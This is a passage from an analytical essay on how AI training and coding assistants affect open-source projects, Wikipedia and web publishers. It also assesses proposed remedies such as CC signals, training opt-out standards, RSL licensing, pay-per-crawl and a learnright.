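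Wikipedia has fared much better than Stack Overflow. PPC Land reports that Wikipedia's human traffic fell by 8% over a year, while total visits rose because of crawlers. The fall in reading doesn't show that anyone has stopped writing for Wikipedia, and it comes mostly from changes in how people get answers rather than from how companies train models.

Crawlers cause a separate problem, partly because AI developers collect articles and pictures in bulk for training. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used to deliver images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mainly because of automated programs. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive requests. People mostly read popular articles, and Wikimedia keeps copies of these in data centres near readers. Crawlers request everything, including obscure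 pages that have to come from its main data centres, which costs more.

Crawling is the clearest case of an AI company taking something that Wikipedia can run out of, because serving an article a million times uses up money that donors gave for other purposes. That is wrong whatever the article's licence, and even Stephen Downes, who doesn't believe in a social contract, asks crawlers not to overwhelm his site.

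### Tailwind's missing customers

There is less research on open-source projects. *Beyond Code* (2025) found no earlier studies of how generative AI affects knowledge sharing within them, so much of the argument has focused on Tailwind CSS.

Tailwind is free, and the company behind it earns money from commercial products that people discover in the documentation. On 6 January 2026 the company laid off three of its four engineers. PPC Land (2026) reported that Tailwind's founder, Adam Wathan, revealed this while turning down a request to publish a version of the documentation for language models. According to The Decoder, three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee remained.

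Wathan said that visits to Tailwind's documentation had fallen 40% since early 2023. In comments quoted by Willison (2026), he said that revenue was down nearly 80% and that making Tailwind easier to use no longer helped pay for its upkeep.

Revenue fell twice as much as visits did, so lost visits are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Tailwind's company sells ready-made parts of web pages, and a coding assistant can now produce similar parts on request. A customer may still visit the documentation, see the products and decide that she doesn't need them. The MIT licence allows this kind of competition. It never guaranteed the company visitors or customers, although Wathan had good reason to count on both when nearly everyone who used Tailwind had to read its documentation.

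The effects of training and use are hard to separate here. Coding assistants write Tailwind well partly because they have learned from a lot of public Tailwind code. But the company would lose the same human visitors to an assistant that read the documentation afresh every time, which is presumably why Wathan was reluctant to make the documentation easier for AI tools to read. His refusal also meant sharing slightly less, because he kept the documentation public but declined to do unpaid work that would mainly have helped those tools.

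### Why a popular library might disappear

In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if many projects ended up in Tailwind's position. "Vibe coding" means telling an AI agent what a program should do and letting it choose and assemble the code, often without reading any of it.

In their economic model, a developer pays to write a program before she knows how good it will be. She then releases it only if she expects the rewards to exceed the cost of documenting and maintaining it. Her rewards come from people who use the program directly, because they read the documentation, learn her name, and may hire her or buy something. Someone whose AI agent installs the program does none of this. The share of use that goes through AI is:

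v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

- v is the share of users who rely on an AI agent.
- ζ (zeta) is how productive it is to use a program through AI, compared with using it directly. A value of 1 means that they are equally productive.
- θ (theta) is how readily people switch when one way becomes better than the other.

Koren and colleagues set θ, which measures how strongly users respond to differences in productivity, at 3 or 4, based on experiments with coding assistants. At 3, half of users would rely on AI if working with it were as productive as working without it, and about 69% would if it were 1.3 times as productive.

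AI makes the developer's next program cheaper to write, but it also reduces her reward in proportion to the share of use that goes through AI. The loss is much bigger than the saving. If that share is 70%, development costs fall by about 12%, while the reward per user and, in the long run, the number of released programs both fall by 70%. With the study's preferred settings, people end up getting about 36% less benefit from software, even though each remaining program is easier to use.

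The model gives a different result if only professional programmers use AI and everyone else still deals with projects directly. More people then start projects, the average quality of projects rises, and the number released stays the same. The damage in the model therefore comes entirely from the loss of direct users, and it doesn't depend on AI companies having trained on anyone's code without permission.

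The model also assumes that developers release programs for what they can get from users, including reputation and job offers. In Lakhani and Wolf's survey, enjoyment, learning and need were more common reasons. A programmer who wrote a date library for her own use has little reason to delete it when visits fall, though she may stop answering strangers' bug reports. Companies also pay for a lot of open-source work whether or not anyone reads the documentation. Koren and colleagues calculate that if people who use AI contributed nothing, 84% of developers' income would have to come from funding like this for as many people to start projects as before.

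They describe their paper as a call to action rather than a prophecy, and its title goes well beyond the evidence. Uploads of code to public GitHub projects were still rising in 2025. That is consistent with their model, because AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody else will ever use, but no one has yet measured the collapse the model predicts.

### Kefir

Kefir is a compiler for the C programming language, written by one developer and published under the GPL. The developer used to treat free release as the default, but has stopped publishing new versions. The developer said that companies training language models seemed to benefit most from this unpaid work, and that what they do goes against the intentions behind choosing the GPL. "Publication has ceased to be the 'null hypothesis' for me," the developer wrote. The source code of earlier versions is still available.

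This developer's explanation is closer than any survey answer to what someone would say if an implicit social contract had been broken. The developer set out an expectation in a licence, came to believe that companies were defeating its purpose, and stopped sharing as a result. The developer did not give lost income or a fall in visitors as the reason. The developer also writes code by hand for pleasure and can keep doing so in private, so publishing was the easiest part to give up.

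Several programmers who discussed the announcement online said they had also stopped publishing or were thinking about it. Others replied that people had always taken free software without giving anything back, and that anyone who released it had accepted that risk. Either view can be right for the people who hold it, depending on the licences they chose. Unlike Kefir's developer, some people have kept publishing, including the Asahi Linux team, which adopted stricter terms.

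SourceHut (2026), which hosts Kefir's code, shares the developer's anger. In an August post, it accused AI companies of taking open-source software "by force and without regard for the wishes of the software authors" and then charging rent for what their models produce. But the examples of a few principled people and one sympathetic company don't show how many projects have closed for this reason, and nobody can count the libraries that programmers have decided not to publish.

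### Money

AI companies give some things back. In January 2026 the Python Software Foundation, which supports the programming language that most AI researchers use, announced that Anthropic would give it $1.5 million over two years, largely for security. Two months later the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million for open-source security from a group that included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Within days of the layoffs, Google and other companies also offered to sponsor Tailwind.

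A 2024 survey cited by Koren and colleagues estimates that organisations of all kinds contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly through their employees' time. The $12.5 million is about 0.16% of that total. The comparison is unfair to the larger donors because the total includes their own employees' time. Engineers at Meta created PyTorch and engineers at Google created TensorFlow, two free software libraries that much of the AI industry was built on. No comparable figure exists for what AI companies gained by training on free code, so we can't work out what share of it they have returned.

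Grants to foundations don't reach the date library's author, but they are a reasonable way to repay a debt owed to maintainers in general. The emphasis on security is convenient for the donors, who run the same software. The money is no less useful to Python as a result, but it looks partly like maintenance of software the donors rely on.

### Paid access

Wikimedia sells companies a fast, reliable feed of its articles through a service called Wikimedia Enterprise. Google was an early customer, and in January 2026 Wikimedia named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers too. They pay for delivery, since the articles are free to everyone. This is an unusually fitting way to give back, because a company that uses the feed helps pay for the servers and has less need to crawl the site. Editors receive none of the money, but their licence doesn't require payment.

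Other deals send money to the owner of a site rather than to the people who wrote its contents. In 2024, a partnership with Stack Overflow gave OpenAI direct access to the site's answers. Some users tried to delete or overwrite their answers in protest, and moderators restored the posts and suspended the users. The site had the right to keep the answers because contributors had licensed them permanently. It was still an odd way to treat volunteers, who couldn't withdraw their answers even though the company was now selling access to them.

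Reddit has done better from such deals. Its data licensing revenue reached $36 million in one quarter, PPC Land reports. Stack Overflow has far less bargaining power because anyone may already copy its answers under the terms of an open licence. AI companies therefore tend to pay the sites that can refuse them, and the people who released their work most freely are in the worst position to ask for anything in return. This gives creators a good reason to stop sharing so freely.

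### Open models

Some companies publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence in January 2025, and OpenAI released two models under another permissive licence that August. A programmer can run these models on her own machine, adapt them and build them into her products without paying. That is a much more relevant return than a donation for someone who wanted her code to benefit everybody.

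Releasing open-weight models comes closest to what copyleft authors wanted, but still falls short. DeepSeek and OpenAI didn't publish the data they trained these models on, and the licences let other companies make closed versions. The models OpenAI released are valuable, but it kept the strongest ones, which it sells access to, for itself.

### Free tools and bug reports

In February 2026, Anthropic offered maintainers of popular open-source projects six free months of its most expensive individual subscription. Maintainers could get a lot of work done with it, but the offer is also a free trial of a product they may want to pay for when it ends. Those who object to how the model was trained are unlikely to feel that free access makes up for it.

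Bug fixes are a more natural gift between programmers. In March 2026 Anthropic and Mozilla announced that Claude had found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla fixed them. Work like this protects hundreds of millions of people and would have been expensive to commission.

A bug report without a fix can be a burden, though. In late 2025 the volunteers behind FFmpeg, a video program used almost everywhere, complained that Google's AI had reported a flaw in their code for playing video from a 1990s computer game. Google had announced a deadline for publishing the details but supplied no fix or money. Other people send reports that are wrong. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said that 20% of the security reports he received in 2025 were AI-generated nonsense, which volunteers had to spend hours checking.

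Some projects don't want AI-written contributions. Anthropic's Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, is written in the programming language Zig. Bun's developers modified their own copy of Zig's compiler to make Bun compile four times as fast. They published the code but said they didn't plan to offer it to Zig, because Zig bans contributions written by language models, as Willison (2026) explains. Zig's reasons include its maintainers' limited time to review contributions. Willison notes that one of Zig's main contributors said they would have turned down this change anyway, because it affected the language's design. Bun did share its improvement, since anyone can study and reuse the faster compiler, but Zig's developers had no use for it in that form.

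## What new terms have been proposed?

When an AI company donates money or gives out free subscriptions, it decides for itself what it owes and to whom. Since 2025, several groups have tried to write terms that creators could hold companies to instead. Some want companies to ask permission before training, while others want them to name their sources, pay, or share what they build. The proposals also differ in the consequences a company would face for ignoring them, and some would impose none.

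### CC signals

Creative Commons announced CC signals in June 2025, calling them a new social contract for the age of AI. Under the original plan, the steward of a large collection, such as an archive or an encyclopaedia, would attach one of four short statements that both people and crawlers could read. The steward didn't need to own the copyright, but was supposed to choose the statement with the contributors.

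| Signal | What the AI developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Credit | Give credit in a way that suits how it uses the collection |
| Credit and direct contribution | Also give money or help to the collection's steward |
| Credit and ecosystem contribution | Also give money or help to the wider commons it benefits from |
| Credit and open | Also make the AI system open, by one of several published definitions |

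Creative Commons intended the signals to get something back from developers for training, not to limit it. At a minimum, a developer would have to cite the dataset, and a chatbot that looked up pages would have to link to the collection. A company using Wikipedia would therefore name Wikipedia but not the people who wrote the article. The terms for contributions were looser, with developers giving what they judged in good faith to be fair, based on how much they used the collection and what they could afford. Creative Commons warned stewards not to count on recovering their costs this way.

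In technical terms, a signal was an opt-out with an exception. Laurent Le Meur passed on an example to a web standards mailing list:

`Content-Usage: train-genai=n;exceptions=cc-cr-ec`

A website would send this line with a page. The first part disallows generative AI training, and the second makes an exception for developers who give credit (cr) and contribute to the ecosystem (ec).

The signals would often have had no legal force. Creative Commons compared them to "defining manners for machines" and expected many developers to comply, because crawlers had mostly respected robots.txt for years and people follow Creative Commons licences although hardly anyone sues over them. That was optimistic, because a norm in Bicchieri's sense requires people to believe that others follow it, as well as to know what is expected of them. The signals would show companies what creators expect, but would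 give them no reason to think that their competitors were complying.

According to Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026), the people it consulted objected that signals without enforcement "do not meaningfully shift power". The organisation considered rewriting its licences instead, but it had deliberately designed them not to control anything beyond copyright. Some of its supporters regarded any tool for controlling AI uses outside copyright as a betrayal, while others thought such a tool was essential.

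Creative Commons has since turned the idea into a standard contract. According to *Advancing CC Signals* (2026), an organisation would use it when offering bulk access to its collection, for instance as a download. Representatives of the Wikimedia Foundation, Cambridge University Press and Assessment, the Munch Museum and others discussed the contract in Chicago in November 2026. Several organisations are exploring early adoption, but nobody has adopted it yet because the first test version is not due until early 2027.

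A contract fixes the biggest weakness of the unwritten understanding, which is that a company's consent has to be inferred from what it downloaded. A company that signs has expressly agreed to the terms. But the contract can't bind a company that never signs and crawls the public pages. Creative Commons licences also forbid anyone who passes on a work from adding terms that restrict what recipients may do with it, so the new conditions will probably have to attach to the delivery service rather than to the articles. The contract is also meant for institutions with large collections, which leaves out someone who has published a single software library for reading dates.

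The promise of credit has become more modest. In May 2026, Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* called the lack of credit in language models a result of design choices and said that attribution "must be a requirement". By November, the organisation was introducing a separate idea, SourceConnection, because developers generally can't trace an answer to a particular training source. Hollich (2026), in *Keeping the Internet Human*, describes the aim of SourceConnection as making connections to sources more transparent. This is more realistic, but it would give a programmer who wants her name beside her code less than her licence already requires.

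### Opting out of training

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has worked for nearly two years on a way for website owners to state their preferences about AI use of their content. The work is meant to address a gap in robots.txt, which covers fetching pages but not what companies do with them afterwards. An owner can partly control use now by, for example, blocking OpenAI's training crawler and allowing its search crawler, but this requires a separate rule for each crawler and works only if the company uses different crawlers for different purposes.

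The IETF's draft lets owners state separate preferences about training, AI answers and search. A Japanese guide for site owners, AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), notes that the proposal was still a draft at the end of October and doesn't guarantee that anyone will comply.

Kevin Kelley of Anthropic has proposed a simpler method. A robots.txt file groups its rules under lines that name a crawler. *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, Kelley's draft, would let site owners name a purpose there instead, such as "no AI training", and list the pages it applies to in the usual way. In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support it. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, cautions that much of the coverage left out the longer standards process and the policy debates around it. The proposal is one person's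 draft, not an IETF standard. On 25 November, Nottingham (2026) wrote to the IETF group's mailing list about how to deal with competition law, in *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*.

The announcements still matter for the social contract argument. In 2024, Microsoft's head of AI described web content as "freeware", with a possible exception for sites that had refused crawling. Two years later, Microsoft and three of its main competitors say they will support a standard way to refuse training. A blogger who uses it will be able to cite the companies' public statements, which is much better than relying on custom.

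An opt-out addresses the complaint that companies never asked creators for permission. But it brings creators no credit or money, and it comes too late for anything companies have already trained on. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, list other limits. An author can't opt out every copy of her work, and she may not control the robots.txt file of the site that hosts it. Newer models can also learn from text that an older model produced, and then nobody can tell whose work that text came from.

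Hutiri and colleagues, who work for Sony's AI research company, would rather have developers leave work out by default and check consent each time someone uses a model. If a user asked for a song in a certain musician's style, a software agent would compare the request with conditions the musician had set, such as allowing classroom use but not advertising. This could work for famous styles and voices but would do little for most released code, because someone who asks an assistant for code to read a date doesn't name the library it learned from.

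### Licences and prices that crawlers can read

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a website set terms for crawlers as well as refuse them. The owner adds a line to robots.txt that points to a licence file, which specifies whether the content is free to use, requires credit, or requires payment. The owner can charge, for example, each time a crawler fetches a page or a model uses it in an answer. Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and other publishers backed RSL when it launched in September 2025. An associated organisation offers to negotiate on behalf of its members, much as royalty collectors do for songwriters.

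RSL also has options for people who don't want payment. *Integrating Choices in Open Standards*, a Creative Commons post, describes one that allows free reuse if the user gives visible credit and a working link to the source. Creative Commons also worked with RSL's developers on an option that asks for a contribution instead of a fixed price. These options are closer than a fee to what many bloggers and Wikipedia editors wanted. But RSL's backers at launch were mostly the people who hoped to receive credit and money, and publishers' endorsement of a licence doesn't show that AI companies accept its terms.

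In July 2025 Cloudflare began a private trial of Pay Per Crawl, which lets site owners set a price for each request. A crawler that offers to pay gets the page, and any other gets the error message "402 Payment Required" with the price. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the site owner. Because Cloudflare can withhold the page, this system is much harder to ignore than a stated preference, provided that Cloudflare recognises the crawler. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in a web where site owners need a company to control crawlers' access.

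These per-request charges address the complaint that crawlers overload servers, because a company that makes more requests pays more. But they are a poor measure of what a company gains from training. A company could pay a cent to fetch an essay once, then train every future model on the stored copy. A company whose chatbot fetched the same essay every day and credited the author with a link would pay far more.

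### A legal right over training

*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, by Frank Pasquale, Thomas Malone and Andrew Ting, proposes a "learnright", a new exclusive right for copyright holders to license AI training on their work. It would add to their existing rights, such as the right to copy a work, so a developer would need permission to train even if copying for training was fair use. Pasquale and colleagues expect a market to set reasonable prices because models can learn from so many sources. Other scholars have proposed levies or compulsory licences, under which developers pay but creators can't refuse.

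They also argue that copyright policy currently favours machines that process texts over people who engage with those texts. The volunteer who couldn't publish a Vietnamese translation of a health leaflet illustrates the problem well, though removing restrictions on translators would also fix it.

A learnright is the strongest proposal for the essayist without a licence, who would get both a veto and a chance of payment. But it needs legislation, and it fits released work awkwardly. The date library's author allowed anyone to use her code "without restriction" years before such a right could exist. If that permission covers the new right, she gains nothing. If it doesn't, companies would have to find the people behind millions of small projects, many of whom no longer answer email and never wanted a fee. A law could avoid this by treating open licences and CC0 as permission to train, but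 people who chose them would then get nothing from the new right.

The people the market does cover could also be disappointed, because buyers with many sources can turn down any single author. Large publishers and record companies, which control thousands of works, would have much more bargaining power than a blogger.

### A new internet bargain

In October 2026, Creative Commons and Public Knowledge, a US technology policy campaign group, proposed replacing the web's old bargain. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, describe that bargain as content in exchange for acknowledgement and traffic. They think it has broken down because two other groups are fencing off the knowledge commons, much as landowners once enclosed common land.

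Macpherson and Tumadóttir call what AI companies do "extractive enclosure". The companies treat human knowledge as free raw material, sign exclusive contracts for the best data, lobby against laws that would require them to disclose what they use, and sometimes crawl sites that have told them not to. Publishers and other rights holders respond with "defensive enclosure", which includes blocks, lawsuits, stricter licences and demands for new laws. Macpherson and Tumadóttir think the likely result is a deal that benefits large AI companies and rights holders but shuts out everyone else.

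The word "enclosure" fits exclusive contracts, because they stop other developers from using the same material. Training on a web page encloses nothing, since the page stays where it was. A company that ignores robots.txt is trespassing rather than enclosing, although it gives the site's owner a reason to restrict access. According to a report that Macpherson and Tumadóttir cite, 30% of web scrapes violate explicit robots.txt instructions.

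Werdmuller (2026), in *To protect the web, we need to renegotiate its value*, summarises the positions they take:

- Training on content is fair use.
- The law should protect scraping in the public interest, such as by researchers and journalists.
- Legislators should not restrict bots without considering the public.
- The web's economics need to change so that publishing openly makes sense again.

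Macpherson and Tumadóttir want companies to change course voluntarily, with policymakers offering incentives or imposing requirements where necessary. Werdmuller agrees with their diagnosis and says it is completely rational for a newsroom to block crawlers, but that nobody yet has a concrete answer to how the economics would change. An answer is more urgent if training is fair use, because creators then can't bargain by threatening to sue over it, and any return has to come from legislation, a contract for better access, or goodwill.

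Stephen Downes repeated his view that there was never a bargain to break. Most people who post online aren't joining a knowledge commons, he wrote, but "just talking to each other". In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Downes (2026) expects the new terms to favour institutions and trample on people who want to share without "being drowned in legalese". He has a point about institutions, since the CC signals contract is designed for them. But he also argues that defensive enclosure is a natural response only for people whose business model always included enclosure, whereas Kefir's developer stopped publishing without ever having such a model.

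### Who else the barriers keep out

A per-page charge aimed at the richest AI companies could leave them as the only ones that can afford to train. Suppose volunteers run a website with 200,000 pages about repairing old radios. AI crawlers are slowing it down, so the volunteers start charging one cent per page. A large AI company can copy the whole site for $2,000 and barely notice the cost. A student studying how repair advice has changed would have to pay the same amount, and so would an archive each time it saved a complete copy. The developers of a small open model who wanted a billion pages from sites with similar prices would need $10 million.

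Blocking all crawlers is worse for the student and the archive, because they can't get in even if they pay. *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, similarly objects that automated access also helps people find, preserve and analyse information. Creative Commons reports that news publishers' technical barriers have already hampered archiving, and that the social network X hurt researchers by putting its data behind a paywall. The ACM, a publisher of computer science research, recommends a licence that bars adaptations and commercial use, which hinders human collaborators.

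One reply is to exempt these people. Creative Commons wants its contract to put more conditions on bulk users that strain a collection's servers and to exempt public-interest uses entirely. The radio volunteers could give the student and the archive free access, but they may not have time to check who is asking. Exempt users can also pass on what they collect. Hollich lists a German ruling that non-profit research bodies may lawfully scrape works to build AI training datasets, and commercial developers can train on such a dataset once it is public. An exemption therefore needs a condition on passing the data to companies that aren't exempt, or those companies could use it to avoid the terms.

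Another reply is to base the charge on the user's means, as the original CC signals did with contributions. This is the best answer for developers of small open models, who may not qualify as a public-interest project but can't pay what Google can. It is harder to automate than a flat price because a site can't tell an operator's finances from its crawler's requests.

Defenders of new terms also question whether the web would stay open without them. Anna Tumadóttir argues in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026) that people who can't share on conditions may restrict access instead, and Creative Commons has concluded that conditional access is sometimes better than none. This argument is persuasive if the radio site would otherwise close its archive. It is less persuasive as a case for a general policy, because most popular websites haven't fully blocked even OpenAI's training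 crawler. If charging becomes as easy as ticking a box, some sites that would have stayed open will probably charge.

The volunteers could avoid most of the problem by charging for a service instead of for access to knowledge. They could publish the whole site as a free download every few months, limit how fast any crawler can fetch pages, and sell a constantly updated feed to companies that want one. The student and the archive would lose nothing, and the small model's developers would get the same text as Google a little later. Wikimedia already does roughly this. It wouldn't make the companies credit anybody, but it would stop their crawlers from adding to the volunteers' server costs.

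### Matching the remedy to the release

Consent suits the unlicensed essay best. Asking its author, or at least respecting a clear refusal, takes nothing away from anyone who relied on a licence. The opt-out that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI plan to support is an easy way for her to refuse on a site she controls. Payment is also reasonable if she sells her writing, and RSL gives her a way to name a price. A writer who only wants readers would do better to ask for a visible link.

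Credit is the obvious remedy for Tailwind CSS and the date library, because their authors already gave permission to use the code and chose not to charge for it. But the new terms serve these authors badly. RSL's credit option is designed for websites and the CC signals contract for collections, while an opt-out does nothing when a coding assistant reproduces a forty-line function without its notice. Programmers would gain more if coding assistants showed the original notice beside any code they reproduced.

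GNU Readline's developers asked people who used their code to share in return, and money is a poor substitute. The "open" signal in the original CC signals plan came closest to their terms because it required any AI system trained on the work to be open. The proposed copyleft licences for models have a similar requirement. The current contract could too, but Creative Commons hasn't published its text. The Sharing Shift, a project of the Open Knowledge Foundation, is looking for boundaries that creators can enforce, through new licences, technical standards and lawsuits. A company could still avoid these boundaries, like the copyleft terms, by not training on Readline.

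People who used CC0 have waived any right to consent, credit or payment, and it would be strange to demand them on their behalf. Companies can still cite a scientific dataset, as researchers do, and pay for the servers if they download it constantly. Contributing to the wider commons makes more sense than owing something to each author, because the authors wanted to add to what everyone can use.
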